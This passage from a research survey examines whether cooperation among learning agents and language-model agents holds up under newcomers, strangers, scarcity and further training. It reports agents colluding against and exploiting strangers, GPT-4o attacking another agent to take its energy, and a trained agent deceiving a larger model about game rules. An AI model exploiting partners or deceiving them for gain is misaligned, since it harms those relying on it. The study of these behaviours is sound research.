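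In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained 16 agents with different reward functions for 30,000 episodes. In one population, half of the agents received a reward for cooperating with anyone. Overall cooperation reached about 70% early on, fell to about 60% around episode 9,000, then recovered and settled around episode 13,000, so a run that stopped at episode 9,000 would have missed the recovery.

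In another population, half of the agents tried to maximise the total payoff of each pair. Overall cooperation rose from about 60% to 70% during training, while cooperation by the only agent trained purely on its own payoff fell to about 10%.

### What an average can hide

A run's random seed determines its starting networks and random moves, so runs with different seeds can end differently under identical rules. If ten agents play one another in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a cooperation rate of 50% could mean any of the following:

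| What happens | Games in which both cooperate | Average reward per game |
|---|---|---|
| Half the runs cooperate fully and half not at all | 50% | 2 |
| Every group alternates between full cooperation and full defection | 50% | 2 |
| Every agent cooperates at random half the time | 25% | 2.25 |
| In every run, five agents always cooperate and five always defect | 22% | 2.28 |

Averages over all runs can't distinguish split runs from alternating groups, so the researcher has to plot each run over time. If the runs have split, the mechanism works reliably once it starts, and the researcher should look for what determines whether it starts. If five agents always cooperate, they earn 1.33 a game while the defectors earn 3.22, so the cooperation will probably soon disappear.

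When each of the seven agents in Willis and colleagues' Commons Harvest experiments kept 46% of its own reward, the group's total averaged 208 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 231. Since the total can't be much below zero, some runs probably did well while others collapsed. Two runs at 460 and three at 40, for example, would give the same average and almost the same standard deviation. When the agents kept 29%, the average was 540 and the standard deviation only 45, so the average described a typical run quite well.

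Five runs are also too few to rule out frequent failure. If all five succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. With 20 successes out of 20, the upper limit is 14%, and with 30 out of 30, it is about 10%.

Until recently, long computing times were a good reason to do so few runs. Guo and colleagues report that their SocialJax suite can run a billion steps of the Coin Game in under three hours, while Melting Pot takes about 150 hours with one standard training library and 1,300 with another. Twenty runs of that length would take two and a half days instead of four months or more.

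### Adding a selfish newcomer

One way to test whether altruism lasts is to compare a defector's payoff with the altruists' average, as in the earlier example of ten agents who all meet one another. In single rounds, the defector averages 5 per partner and the nine unconditional helpers average 2.67, so defectors can invade. When each pair plays ten rounds and the other nine agents play tit-for-tat, the defector averages 14 per partner and they average 27.67, so retaliation protects them from invasion.

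But a group can lose this protection without any visible change in behaviour. An unconditional helper among tit-for-tat players earns the same 30 per partner as they do, so learning doesn't favour either strategy, and some agents may drift from one to the other. The table shows what happens if some of the nine have done so before the defector arrives:

| Unconditional helpers among the nine | Defector's average per partner | Tit-for-tat player's average per partner |
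|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 27.67 |
| 3 | 26 | 27.67 |
| 4 | 30 | 27.67 |
| 5 | 34 | 27.67 |

With four unconditional helpers, the defector earns more than anyone else, so agents that copy their more successful peers would start to defect. With five, it also earns more than the 30 it would have got by cooperating, so a self-interested learner would start to defect too. The researcher should therefore repeat the newcomer test at several points in training, even if everyone has cooperated throughout.

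An agent that always defects is also a fairly weak invader. If agents can tell which round is the last, a newcomer can play tit for tat for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, earning 32 per partner while the others average 29.67. A better test is to train a selfish newcomer against the group with the group's policies fixed, so that it can find such weaknesses, and then let everyone learn.

The researcher should measure how much more the newcomer earns than a cooperator would in its place, how much the others lose, and how often the others still help after learning from the experience. These measures can diverge. Guo and colleagues mixed agents trained on a common reward with agents trained on their own rewards, and averaged the results over 30 episodes. In their open version of Harvest, an agent did better by cooperating than by defecting if all the others cooperated. Yet a single defector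 severely reduced the others' returns, because it tended to eat the last apple in a patch. The cooperators had learned to leave plenty of apples, and they held back even more when a defector was present.

In a second version of Harvest, the apples are in two separate rooms, and it took more than one defector to do serious damage. A lone defector that emptied one room still had to find the entrance to the other.

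Willis and colleagues, by contrast, found that defecting in Commons Harvest earned more than cooperating, no matter how many others cooperated. The two studies used different maps, group sizes and training, so a newcomer test has to use the exact agents whose stability is in question. Both studies kept the agents' policies fixed when they mixed cooperators with defectors, so it is unclear whether the cooperators would have learned to defend themselves or given up.

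### When helpers and exploiters learn together

Tennant and colleagues' agents faced exploiters from the start. The game closely followed the partner-choice experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, with the same payoffs. There were nine types of agent and nine populations, each with eight agents of one type and one of each other type. The researchers ran each population 20 times.

One type was selfish. Four others had helpful aims: a high total payoff for the pair, equal payoffs, cooperation with anyone, or obedience to a norm against defecting on a partner that had just cooperated. The remaining four had the opposite aims. Both of an agent's networks, one for picking partners and one for playing, learned from its own type of reward, with these results:

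| Type | What it learns from | How it treats others |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | its own payoff | mostly defects, and often picks partners that cooperate even with defectors |
| Norm-following | −5 for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated, otherwise 0 | almost always cooperates, and prefers partners that defect |
| Kind | +5 for cooperating | almost always cooperates by the end |
| Norm-breaking | +5 for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated, otherwise 0 | avoids selfish agents and seeks out kind and norm-following ones |
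| Aggressive | +5 for defecting | defects, and does especially well among norm-followers |

The norm-followers learned to pick partners that had just defected, because they couldn't break the norm with them. Defecting against a cooperator, even by a random move, lost them 5 points. They then kept cooperating with the defectors, although cooperation and retaliation were both worth 0 against a defector.

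Norm-followers earned the lowest game payoffs of all types, and exploiters earned especially high payoffs in populations where norm-followers were the majority. Overall cooperation in those populations was only about 60%, although the norm-followers cooperated almost all the time. Their altruism is not repaid, and it lasts because the designers built in a reward for it. It also keeps exploitation profitable, since nobody punishes exploiters. A small reward for retaliating against defectors might fix both problems, but Tennant and colleagues didn't test one.

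Selfish agents cooperated most when equality-seeking agents were the majority. Both types then cooperated nearly 40% of the time. Mutual defection is as equal an outcome as mutual cooperation, and the population reached equality about equally often through each. The published curves average 20 runs, so the 40% could reflect moderate cooperation in every run or a mix of cooperative and uncooperative runs.

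Anastassacos and colleagues found that populations of purely selfish agents learn to cooperate if they can choose partners. In this experiment, selfish agents mostly defected even when they made up half of the population. The obvious explanation is that helpers who never retaliate give exploiters a permanent supply of victims, so defecting continues to be rewarded. But the two experiments also used different learning settings. A run with 16 selfish agents under the newer settings would show whether the presence of helpers explains the difference.

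### Playing with strangers

Agents that learn together adapt to one another's habits. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) warns that researchers may mistake this for progress, and uses the point to justify always testing with unfamiliar partners. The suite has grown from about 85 test scenarios, when *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced it, to more than 250.

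A researcher first trains a population in one of the suite's worlds, then tests some of its members in the same world alongside "bots", agents that other researchers trained separately to behave in particular ways. In Clean Up, for example, the bots may free-ride, take turns cleaning, or clean only when others do. In a prisoner's dilemma world, some bots cooperate until a partner has defected against them once or twice, then defect permanently.

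In resident mode, most players come from the tested population, and the test is whether they keep cooperating when strangers join. In visitor mode, most players are bots, and the tested agents have to adapt to the bots' behavior. Nobody knows in advance how many agents the test will draw from the population. If some have learned only to clean and others only to eat, the draw may include no cleaners.

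*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition that used these tests. The contest had four worlds: Clean Up, a prisoner's dilemma, a world where agents plant and eat berries, and one where they claim territory. In the final phase, 23 teams faced 51 scenarios they could not prepare for directly, with 80 episodes per scenario.

The score was the average reward of the tested agents, on a scale where 0 was the worst earlier result and 1 the best. Eight of the 23 teams scored above 1. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later reported an average score of about 1.2 for 26 submissions. That set probably leans towards the stronger teams, which could enter up to three submissions each. A score of 1.2 means the agents beat the best earlier result by a fifth of the gap between the best and worst. It doesn't show that they cooperated well,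 because the earlier results may have been poor and the score leaves out what the strangers earned.

### How the best teams got their scores

The designers of the winning entry wrote separate rules for each world instead of having the agents learn, and included ways for the agents to recognise one another. In Clean Up, they lined up along the west wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water became cleaners. In the territory world, they fired a harmless beam when they met, and treated any agent that didn't respond as a stranger. In the prisoner's dilemma, they preferred to collect the resources that count as defection.

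Trivedi and colleagues found three recurring failures among the leading entries. Agents from high-scoring teams often left the strangers with low rewards, especially when those agents followed hand-written rules. The top two teams also did very well in some worlds and very badly in others. Agents often cooperated among themselves at the strangers' expense. In one recording, two agents removed the only stranger from the game and then shared the territory. In another, agents began cleaning the river so that a reciprocating stranger would join in, then left the stranger to clean while they ate apples.

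An experimenter testing for altruism should therefore report the strangers' returns as well as the tested agents' own, with a separate score for each world. Trivedi and colleagues recommend both for future contests, along with more varied scenarios. It is also useful to compare the strangers' returns with what they earn in the same scenario when the tested agents are absent or replaced with selfish ones. If the strangers earn no more with the tested agents than with selfish ones, the altruism is limited to familiar partners.

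Tešić and colleagues tried to find out whether the leading entries had any general ability to cooperate. They estimated seven abilities for each entry, using labels for what each scenario demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. In their model, an entry's expected score is the product of seven numbers, one for each ability. If the scenario demands the ability, the number is the entry's estimated level of it. Otherwise, the number is a "base chance" of doing well without that ability. With a base chance of 0.95, the expected score is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, if the scenario demands none of the abilities, and 0.95⁶ × 0.5, or about 0.37, if it demands one in which the entry's level is 0.5.

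Higher-scoring entries had significantly higher base chances, meaning they did better when the scenario demanded no cooperative ability. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity, following conventions and dealing with newcomers. This was true of both learned and hand-written entries, so hand-written rules alone don't explain the winners' success.

However, the labels were sparse, and the researchers kept only those that were associated with lower scores, which excludes any form of cooperation that made a scenario easier. They also drew ability profiles only for entries whose scores the model predicted reasonably well. The analysis is decent evidence that a high contest score doesn't require altruism, but poor evidence about which entry was the most cooperative.

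Researchers still use these tests unevenly. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains agents in six Melting Pot worlds, including Clean Up, and evaluates them alongside teammates with pre-trained policies. *CoDreamer* (2024) uses Melting Pot worlds but leaves out the test scenarios and gives all agents the group's total reward. A paper can therefore report good results "on Melting Pot" without having tested its agents with a single stranger. (The contest's successor, which *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes, keeps the emphasis on unfamiliar partners but uses agents built on language models.)

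### Changing the environment

Melting Pot leaves the physical world unchanged by design, so agents can pass its tests and still stop helping when food grows more slowly or the group gets bigger. To check for this, a researcher can change one rule and measure helping twice, once with learning switched off and again after the agents have adapted. Agents trained from scratch under the new rule provide a comparison.

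The first measurement shows whether the behaviour carries over, and the second shows whether it still does any good. Altruism fails if helping collapses and doesn't recover, but also, less obviously, if agents keep giving up reward when this no longer benefits anyone. Guo and colleagues found that strongly altruistic agents in Harvest sometimes left so many apples for others that the group's total return fell, and in extreme cases they might pick none. The suite measures restraint by the number of apples left on the map, which would then stay high even though no agent was eating.

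Small changes to an environment can greatly affect the results. In Willis and colleagues' version of Harvest, restraint collapsed when a fifth agent was added. Guo and colleagues trained agents in three versions of Harvest and varied how much weight each agent gave to others' rewards relative to its own. In the two versions with separate rooms, a weight of 0.75 was enough to come within 5% of the best return. In the open version, agents had to value others' rewards as highly as their own. A researcher who tested only a map with rooms would have underestimated how much weight agents need to give others' rewards on the open map.

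These agents learned from scratch on each map, so the experiment doesn't show whether restraint learned on one map carries over to another. An easy test would be to move agents trained in the rooms to the open map, and vice versa.

### How many tests published results pass

Four pieces of work make a useful, if small, sample, because each goes beyond repeating a training run:

| Work | Additional test | Result |
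|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues | selfish and cooperative policies in every mixture | defectors earned more in Commons Harvest before any sharing |
| Guo and colleagues | mixtures of separately trained cooperators and defectors | one defector severely hurt the others in open Harvest |
| Tennant and colleagues | helpers that learn alongside selfish and hostile agents | the most reliable cooperators included the lowest earners |
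| The Melting Pot contest | strangers in 51 new scenarios | eight of 23 teams beat the best earlier result, often at the strangers' expense |

None of the four studies clearly showed altruism passing a test beyond longer training and repeated runs. This doesn't refute their claims, since none was designed to prove that selfish learners become stable altruists. Four studies are also far too few to estimate a success rate for the field.

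Garbus and Pollack's campfire traders did better. Their exchange withstood cheats and partly survived with strangers, but only with learning switched off. If confirmed, the 1998 claim by Zamora and colleagues would go further than any of these results, but its abstract gives no figures to check it against.

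## Repeating the experiments with language-model agents

Most of the learners described so far began with random behaviour and learned the rest from rewards inside the simulation. A language model, by contrast, has been trained on a huge amount of human writing before the experiment starts. A researcher can describe the prisoner's dilemma to it in a paragraph and ask for its move. If it cooperates, it shows a disposition that it acquired in earlier training. This isn't evidence that a selfish learner has become altruistic, because in most of these studies the model doesn't learn from reward and its weights never change.

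The prompt replaces the reward function. Telling a model to maximise its own points corresponds to an altruistic preference of λ = 0, and telling it to maximise the group's total corresponds to λ = 1, to the extent that it follows the instruction. Its behaviour can still change during a game, because it reads the history of play as Weis and colleagues' agents did, but it usually starts afresh in the next game. A few researchers do train language models on social dilemmas by reinforcement learning. Their results, which this section covers last, are closer to the earlier evidence.

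### Repetition works better than reputation

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on four social dilemmas and told each model to maximise its own points. One was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which is a donation game with c = 1 and b = 2, plus one point for each player. The others were a public goods game, a trust game and a pricing game in which players gain by undercutting each other. They ran every combination of models three times and compared several ways of supporting cooperation.

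In the table, a score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the score after simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | What it adds to the game | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | the same partner, with three past rounds visible | 0.59 | 0.99 |
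| Reputation | a new partner each round, whose recent games are visible | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Extended reputation | the same, plus the recent games of the partner's past partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | a mediator with a known rule, which can move for any agent that delegates to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | binding payments that depend on the players' moves | 0.80 | 1.00 |

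Without any of these mechanisms, all the newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games, but this looks more like poor play than generosity. It sometimes identified which action was better for it, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, suspected that one of their three models, Cogito, may have been more cooperative overall because it understood the game less well. The other two needed repeated encounters and competition between groups to keep cooperating. A weak language model can therefore look altruistic because it plays badly, as can a simple learner that hasn't yet discovered what defecting earns.

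Repetition helps both language models and agents trained from scratch, but language models seem to find reciprocity much more easily. The prisoner's dilemma here has a temptation ratio of 1, at which selfish Q-learners with one round of memory defect almost all the time. The language models did better in it than in any of the other three games, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that this is because the game is simple or appears often in the models' training text. A model whose training text describes tit for tat doesn't have to discover the strategy itself. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) reports that language models matched or beat the best-known of 240 classical strategies in the repeated game and responded within a few rounds when a partner switched strategy.

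The models' cooperation didn't depend on the probability of another round, although the discount factor strongly affected simpler learners. This may be only because the researchers tested 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which are all above 1/2, the lowest probability at which two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium with these payoffs. A run at 0.3 would show whether the models take the future into account or cooperate whenever a game has several rounds.

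Reputation did much worse than repetition. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, which weakens the incentive to build a good reputation. The payoffs also made this test harder than Smit and Santos's test with Q-learners. Helping was worthwhile only if it raised an agent's chance of being helped by more than 1/2 in this prisoner's dilemma, compared with 1/10 in Smit and Santos's test. The Q-learners also saw ready-made reputation labels, whereas the language models had to judge raw records. Giving the language models such labels would be a useful next step.

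The scores after selection are impressive, but selection only changed the mix of six fixed models, none of which could develop a new way to exploit the others. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that permanent defection by everyone remains an equilibrium under each mechanism, so high scores don't show that groups would recover from a collapse in cooperation.

According to the models' written reasoning, most decisions were at least partly self-interested, including decisions to cooperate. The cooperation is therefore mostly repaid altruism, as one would expect from models told to maximise their own points. The exact proportions are somewhat uncertain because GPT-5.2, one of the six models, classified the reasons.

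### Scarcity and gifts of energy

*The Energy Society*, mentioned earlier for its mixed results under scarcity, puts five small language models in a world where every token they generate uses energy, with larger models using more per token. They earn energy by answering exam questions, which the simulation calls jobs. An agent that runs out is switched off until another agent donates energy to it. Each simulation lasted 30 rounds, and the researchers ran every setting with the same five random seeds.

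When the prompt told the agents to maximise their own energy, they made no donations in the standard version. When it told them to maximise the group's total, donations became common in some models. The table shows what happened under the group goal when the researchers halved the number of jobs:

| Model | Donations as a share of its actions, with 12 jobs and with 6 | Energy earned per unit spent, with 12 jobs and with 6 |
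|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 29%, 24% | 0.71, 0.67 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 3%, 3% | 0.91, 1.27 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9%, 13% | 0.86, 1.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13%, 13% | 0.45, 0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0%, 6% | 0.36, 0.33 |

Two of the small models became more efficient, partly because they attempted more hard jobs and solved more of them. *The Energy Society* suggests that a shorter list also made choosing easier. Another likely reason for the mixed results is that six jobs aren't very scarce for five agents that can each attempt only one per round. Halving the number of jobs did leave fewer well-paid ones, and agents chose the same job more often. But the six-job setting is still closer to the version of Gathering with plenty of apples than to the one in which removing a rival was worthwhile. Cutting the jobs to two or three would be a stronger test.

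The donations were altruistic, and some donors were later switched off themselves. However, almost all the donations in the standard version went to the two largest models, which on average earned less than half of what they spent, so the gifts probably reduced the total that the agents had been told to maximise. The donors may have kept other agents running because that seemed cooperative, without working out whether it helped the group. When the researchers removed the extra charge for large models, no agent ran out of energy and none donated, even under the group goal.

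i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports that, outside such simulations, some agents gave up their own chances of success for their group. METR examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The incident was not a controlled experiment, and its cause is unsettled.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested much harsher scarcity. They placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other energy in the environment. Staying still used one unit per step, and an agent died when its energy reached zero. Agents could share energy, or kill the other agent and take its energy. The prompt described the world and the available actions but set no goal, so the results depend more on the models' existing dispositions than the results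 of the experiments above do.

The published percentages and standard deviations imply six trials for each model and prompt. GPT-4o attacked in five of its six trials and the two Gemini 2.5 models in three each, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in five trials. Calling the situation a game changed some of these results. GPT-4o attacked in one trial instead of five, Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in none instead of three, and GPT-4o-mini, which had neither attacked nor shared before, shared in three.

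The same food supply therefore produced killing, sharing or neither, depending on the model and the prompt's wording. Masumori and Ikegami also observed agents sharing in richer worlds, but those simulations had more agents and different starting conditions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity. Adding a food source to the two-agent trial, with the same models and prompt, would isolate it. Another useful change would be to make gifts more valuable to the recipient than to the giver. In these trials, a unit of energy kept either agent alive for the same time (b = c), so sharing couldn't increase the pair's total survival time.

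Cooperation is harder with a regrowing resource because agents need to understand how their actions affect later supplies. Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, put three agents based on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 into Commons Harvest with two bots that overharvested and attacked their neighbours. To keep the apples growing, the agents had to leave the last apple on each tree and stop the bots from taking it. The agents showed some inclination to cooperate but little understanding of how to do it effectively. Both models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it does show why prompting an agent to be "cooperative" isn't enough in such a world. The newer Harvest experiment by Guo, Fang and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

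### Four moral types

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, simulated a small society of hunter-gatherers in which selection, rather than learning, decided which dispositions survived. Agents could gather plants, hunt together, share food, talk, rob, fight and reproduce. Their prompts assigned them to four types, which their offspring inherited without mutation:

- selfish agents cared only about themselves
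- kin-focused agents helped their relatives
- reciprocators helped those who showed similar concern for others
- universal altruists helped everyone

Each run began with two agents of each type, all controlled by GPT-5-mini, and the researchers recorded which types were still alive at step 80. They wrote altruism into the agents' prompts, much as it was written into rewards in earlier experiments, but the prompts didn't determine which type would do best.

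| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk before acting | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Several types could survive the same run, so the rows add up to more than the number of runs.

Reciprocators led when food was scarce, but they beat universal altruists by only one run out of four. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lead to reciprocators sharing within their coalitions and keeping free-riders out. The result fits the campfire experiment by Garbus and Pollack, in which agents traded more when nights were harsher. There is stronger evidence that scarcity hurt the kin-focused agents, which survived six of eight runs with plentiful food and none of the four with scarce food. If scarcity had no effect on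 their survival, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur about 3% of the time.

Universal altruists led when agents couldn't see one another's types. The proposed explanation is that reciprocators sometimes mistook a cooperative agent for a selfish one, a mistake that agents who help everyone can't make. The evidence for this explanation is weak. Universal altruists survived four of four runs with hidden types and four of eight with visible ones, a difference that chance alone would produce about 14% of the time. Reciprocators also survived a larger share of runs when types were hidden than in the corresponding setting with visible types.

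Zhou and colleagues argue more generally that universal altruism wins when it is hard to judge others. They cite the setting with less time to talk as a second example, but their table shows reciprocators ahead in that setting. They tested two other language models, Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, only in the standard setting, where kin-focused agents again did best. The results on scarcity and hidden types therefore rest on four runs each with one model.

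The poor survival of selfish agents is also less informative than it looks. Offspring start with little health and usually need food from their parents, but the prompt defined selfish agents as giving their offspring no care after birth. Their lineages would have struggled even if no other agent had punished or avoided them. A fairer comparison would give all four types the same attitude to their own offspring and vary only how they treat other agents.

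Despite these problems, the result on visibility agrees with Son and colleagues' finding that learners cooperated more easily when identities were hidden. Tewolde and colleagues' models likewise did worse with the extended reputation records. Visible identities made learning harder for Son and colleagues' cooperators, whereas the language models may have had trouble using a long history, a problem that better models could overcome. Hiding a label that reveals an agent's moral type also differs from hiding its name or its past behaviour. An experiment with one set of language models could hide each in turn.

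### Training language models on social dilemmas

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's cooperation would survive further learning, which none of the experiments above did. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, they trained models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, on three repeated two-player games. At first, each model played against itself and learned only from its own reward.

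The first game was the prisoner's dilemma, with its name removed and its actions relabelled A and B so that the models couldn't just recall the usual advice. In the second, two agents proposed how to divide hats, books and balls, which they valued differently. The third, Trust-and-Split, also let them talk. In each round, a private hand of rock, paper or scissors determined which agent valued the coins at 10 points each and which at 1.

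With ten coins, two agents that both demand everything get five coins each. One earns 50 points and the other 5, for an average of 27.5. If the agent that values the coins less lets its partner take all ten, it loses 5 points and its partner gains 50. Since the roles are random, two agents that always do this average 50 points each per round. This is a very mild dilemma, because the partner gains ten times what the agent loses.

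Training the agents on their own rewards still made them greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model cooperated to some extent at first and then stopped. In Trust-and-Split, agents honestly revealed their hands and then demanded all the coins. The cooperative disposition that models bring from earlier training therefore did not survive further learning, the first test of stability.

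Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, the method mentioned earlier. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than that agent's average. The method replaces the agent's own advantage, A₁, with

A₁ + βγ × A₂ × (discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages)

where A₂ is the partner's advantage and β sets the strength of the effect. Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its partner, and βγ is 0.5. If the agent's past advantages add up to +2, the result is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1, and the agent learns to cooperate. If they add up to −2, the result is −3, and it learns to withhold help. This is close to tit for tat, but the agent learns it from rewards.

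The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B with eight random seeds. These are the average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split:

| What the agent learned from | With a copy of itself | With an agent trained on the sum of both rewards | With an agent trained on its own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 50.6 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 44.9 | 26.2 |

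Agents trained on the sum of the agents' rewards cooperated almost perfectly with each other but were easy to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some reward when playing with each other, but were nearly as well protected against greedy partners as greedy agents were. In the game with hats, books and balls, two copies of such an agent together earned about 86% of the highest possible total reward.

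Two of the eight seeds behind the average of 41.6 ended in greedy play. If those two each earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, which would give almost exactly the standard deviation that Piche and colleagues report. The method worked well when it succeeded, but with two failures in eight seeds, its true failure rate could be as high as 60% at the 95% confidence level.

The researchers also ran the harder version of the newcomer test, in which they trained a selfish agent against a fixed opponent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason only briefly, the newcomer learned to take more and more of the reward, partly by claiming that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. Against the Advantage Alignment agents, the newcomer learned to cooperate because it earned more that way. This is better evidence of stability than most of the simulations with small networks provide, although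 the opponents couldn't keep learning.

Whether these agents are altruistic when it doesn't benefit them depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with a partner that always cooperated, even though defecting would have earned them more. In the other two games, they partly exploited such partners. In Trust-and-Split, they earned 44.9 a round while their partner earned 37.1.

During training, the agents sometimes played against older versions of themselves. Training failed without this in the game with hats, books and balls, but playing against older versions alone left the agents greedy in every run. Varied partners had been enough for Weis and colleagues' ordinary learners, probably because randomly drawn strategies vary much more than an agent's past versions. Advantage Alignment also requires access to the partner's rewards during training, so it wouldn't suit competitors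 that keep their results private.

Piche and colleagues tested their agents with new partners, but in the main experiments they didn't test whether an agent trained in one game cooperates in another. Their method also didn't transfer easily from Qwen to Olmo 3 7B. When they trained Olmo with the same settings, all three runs broke down and the model began to produce malformed output. They also note that behaviour can depend on the format in which the model has to state its action.

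*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) proposes training language models in worlds such as Melting Pot, which researchers have mostly used for evaluation, and adding persistent reputations. It argues that resetting the world after each episode removes the pressure that produces social structure. A smaller first step would be to train agents in the relabelled prisoner's dilemma and test them, without further training, in Trust-and-Split. If they demanded every coin there, they would have learned to reciprocate in one game without becoming generally disposed to help.
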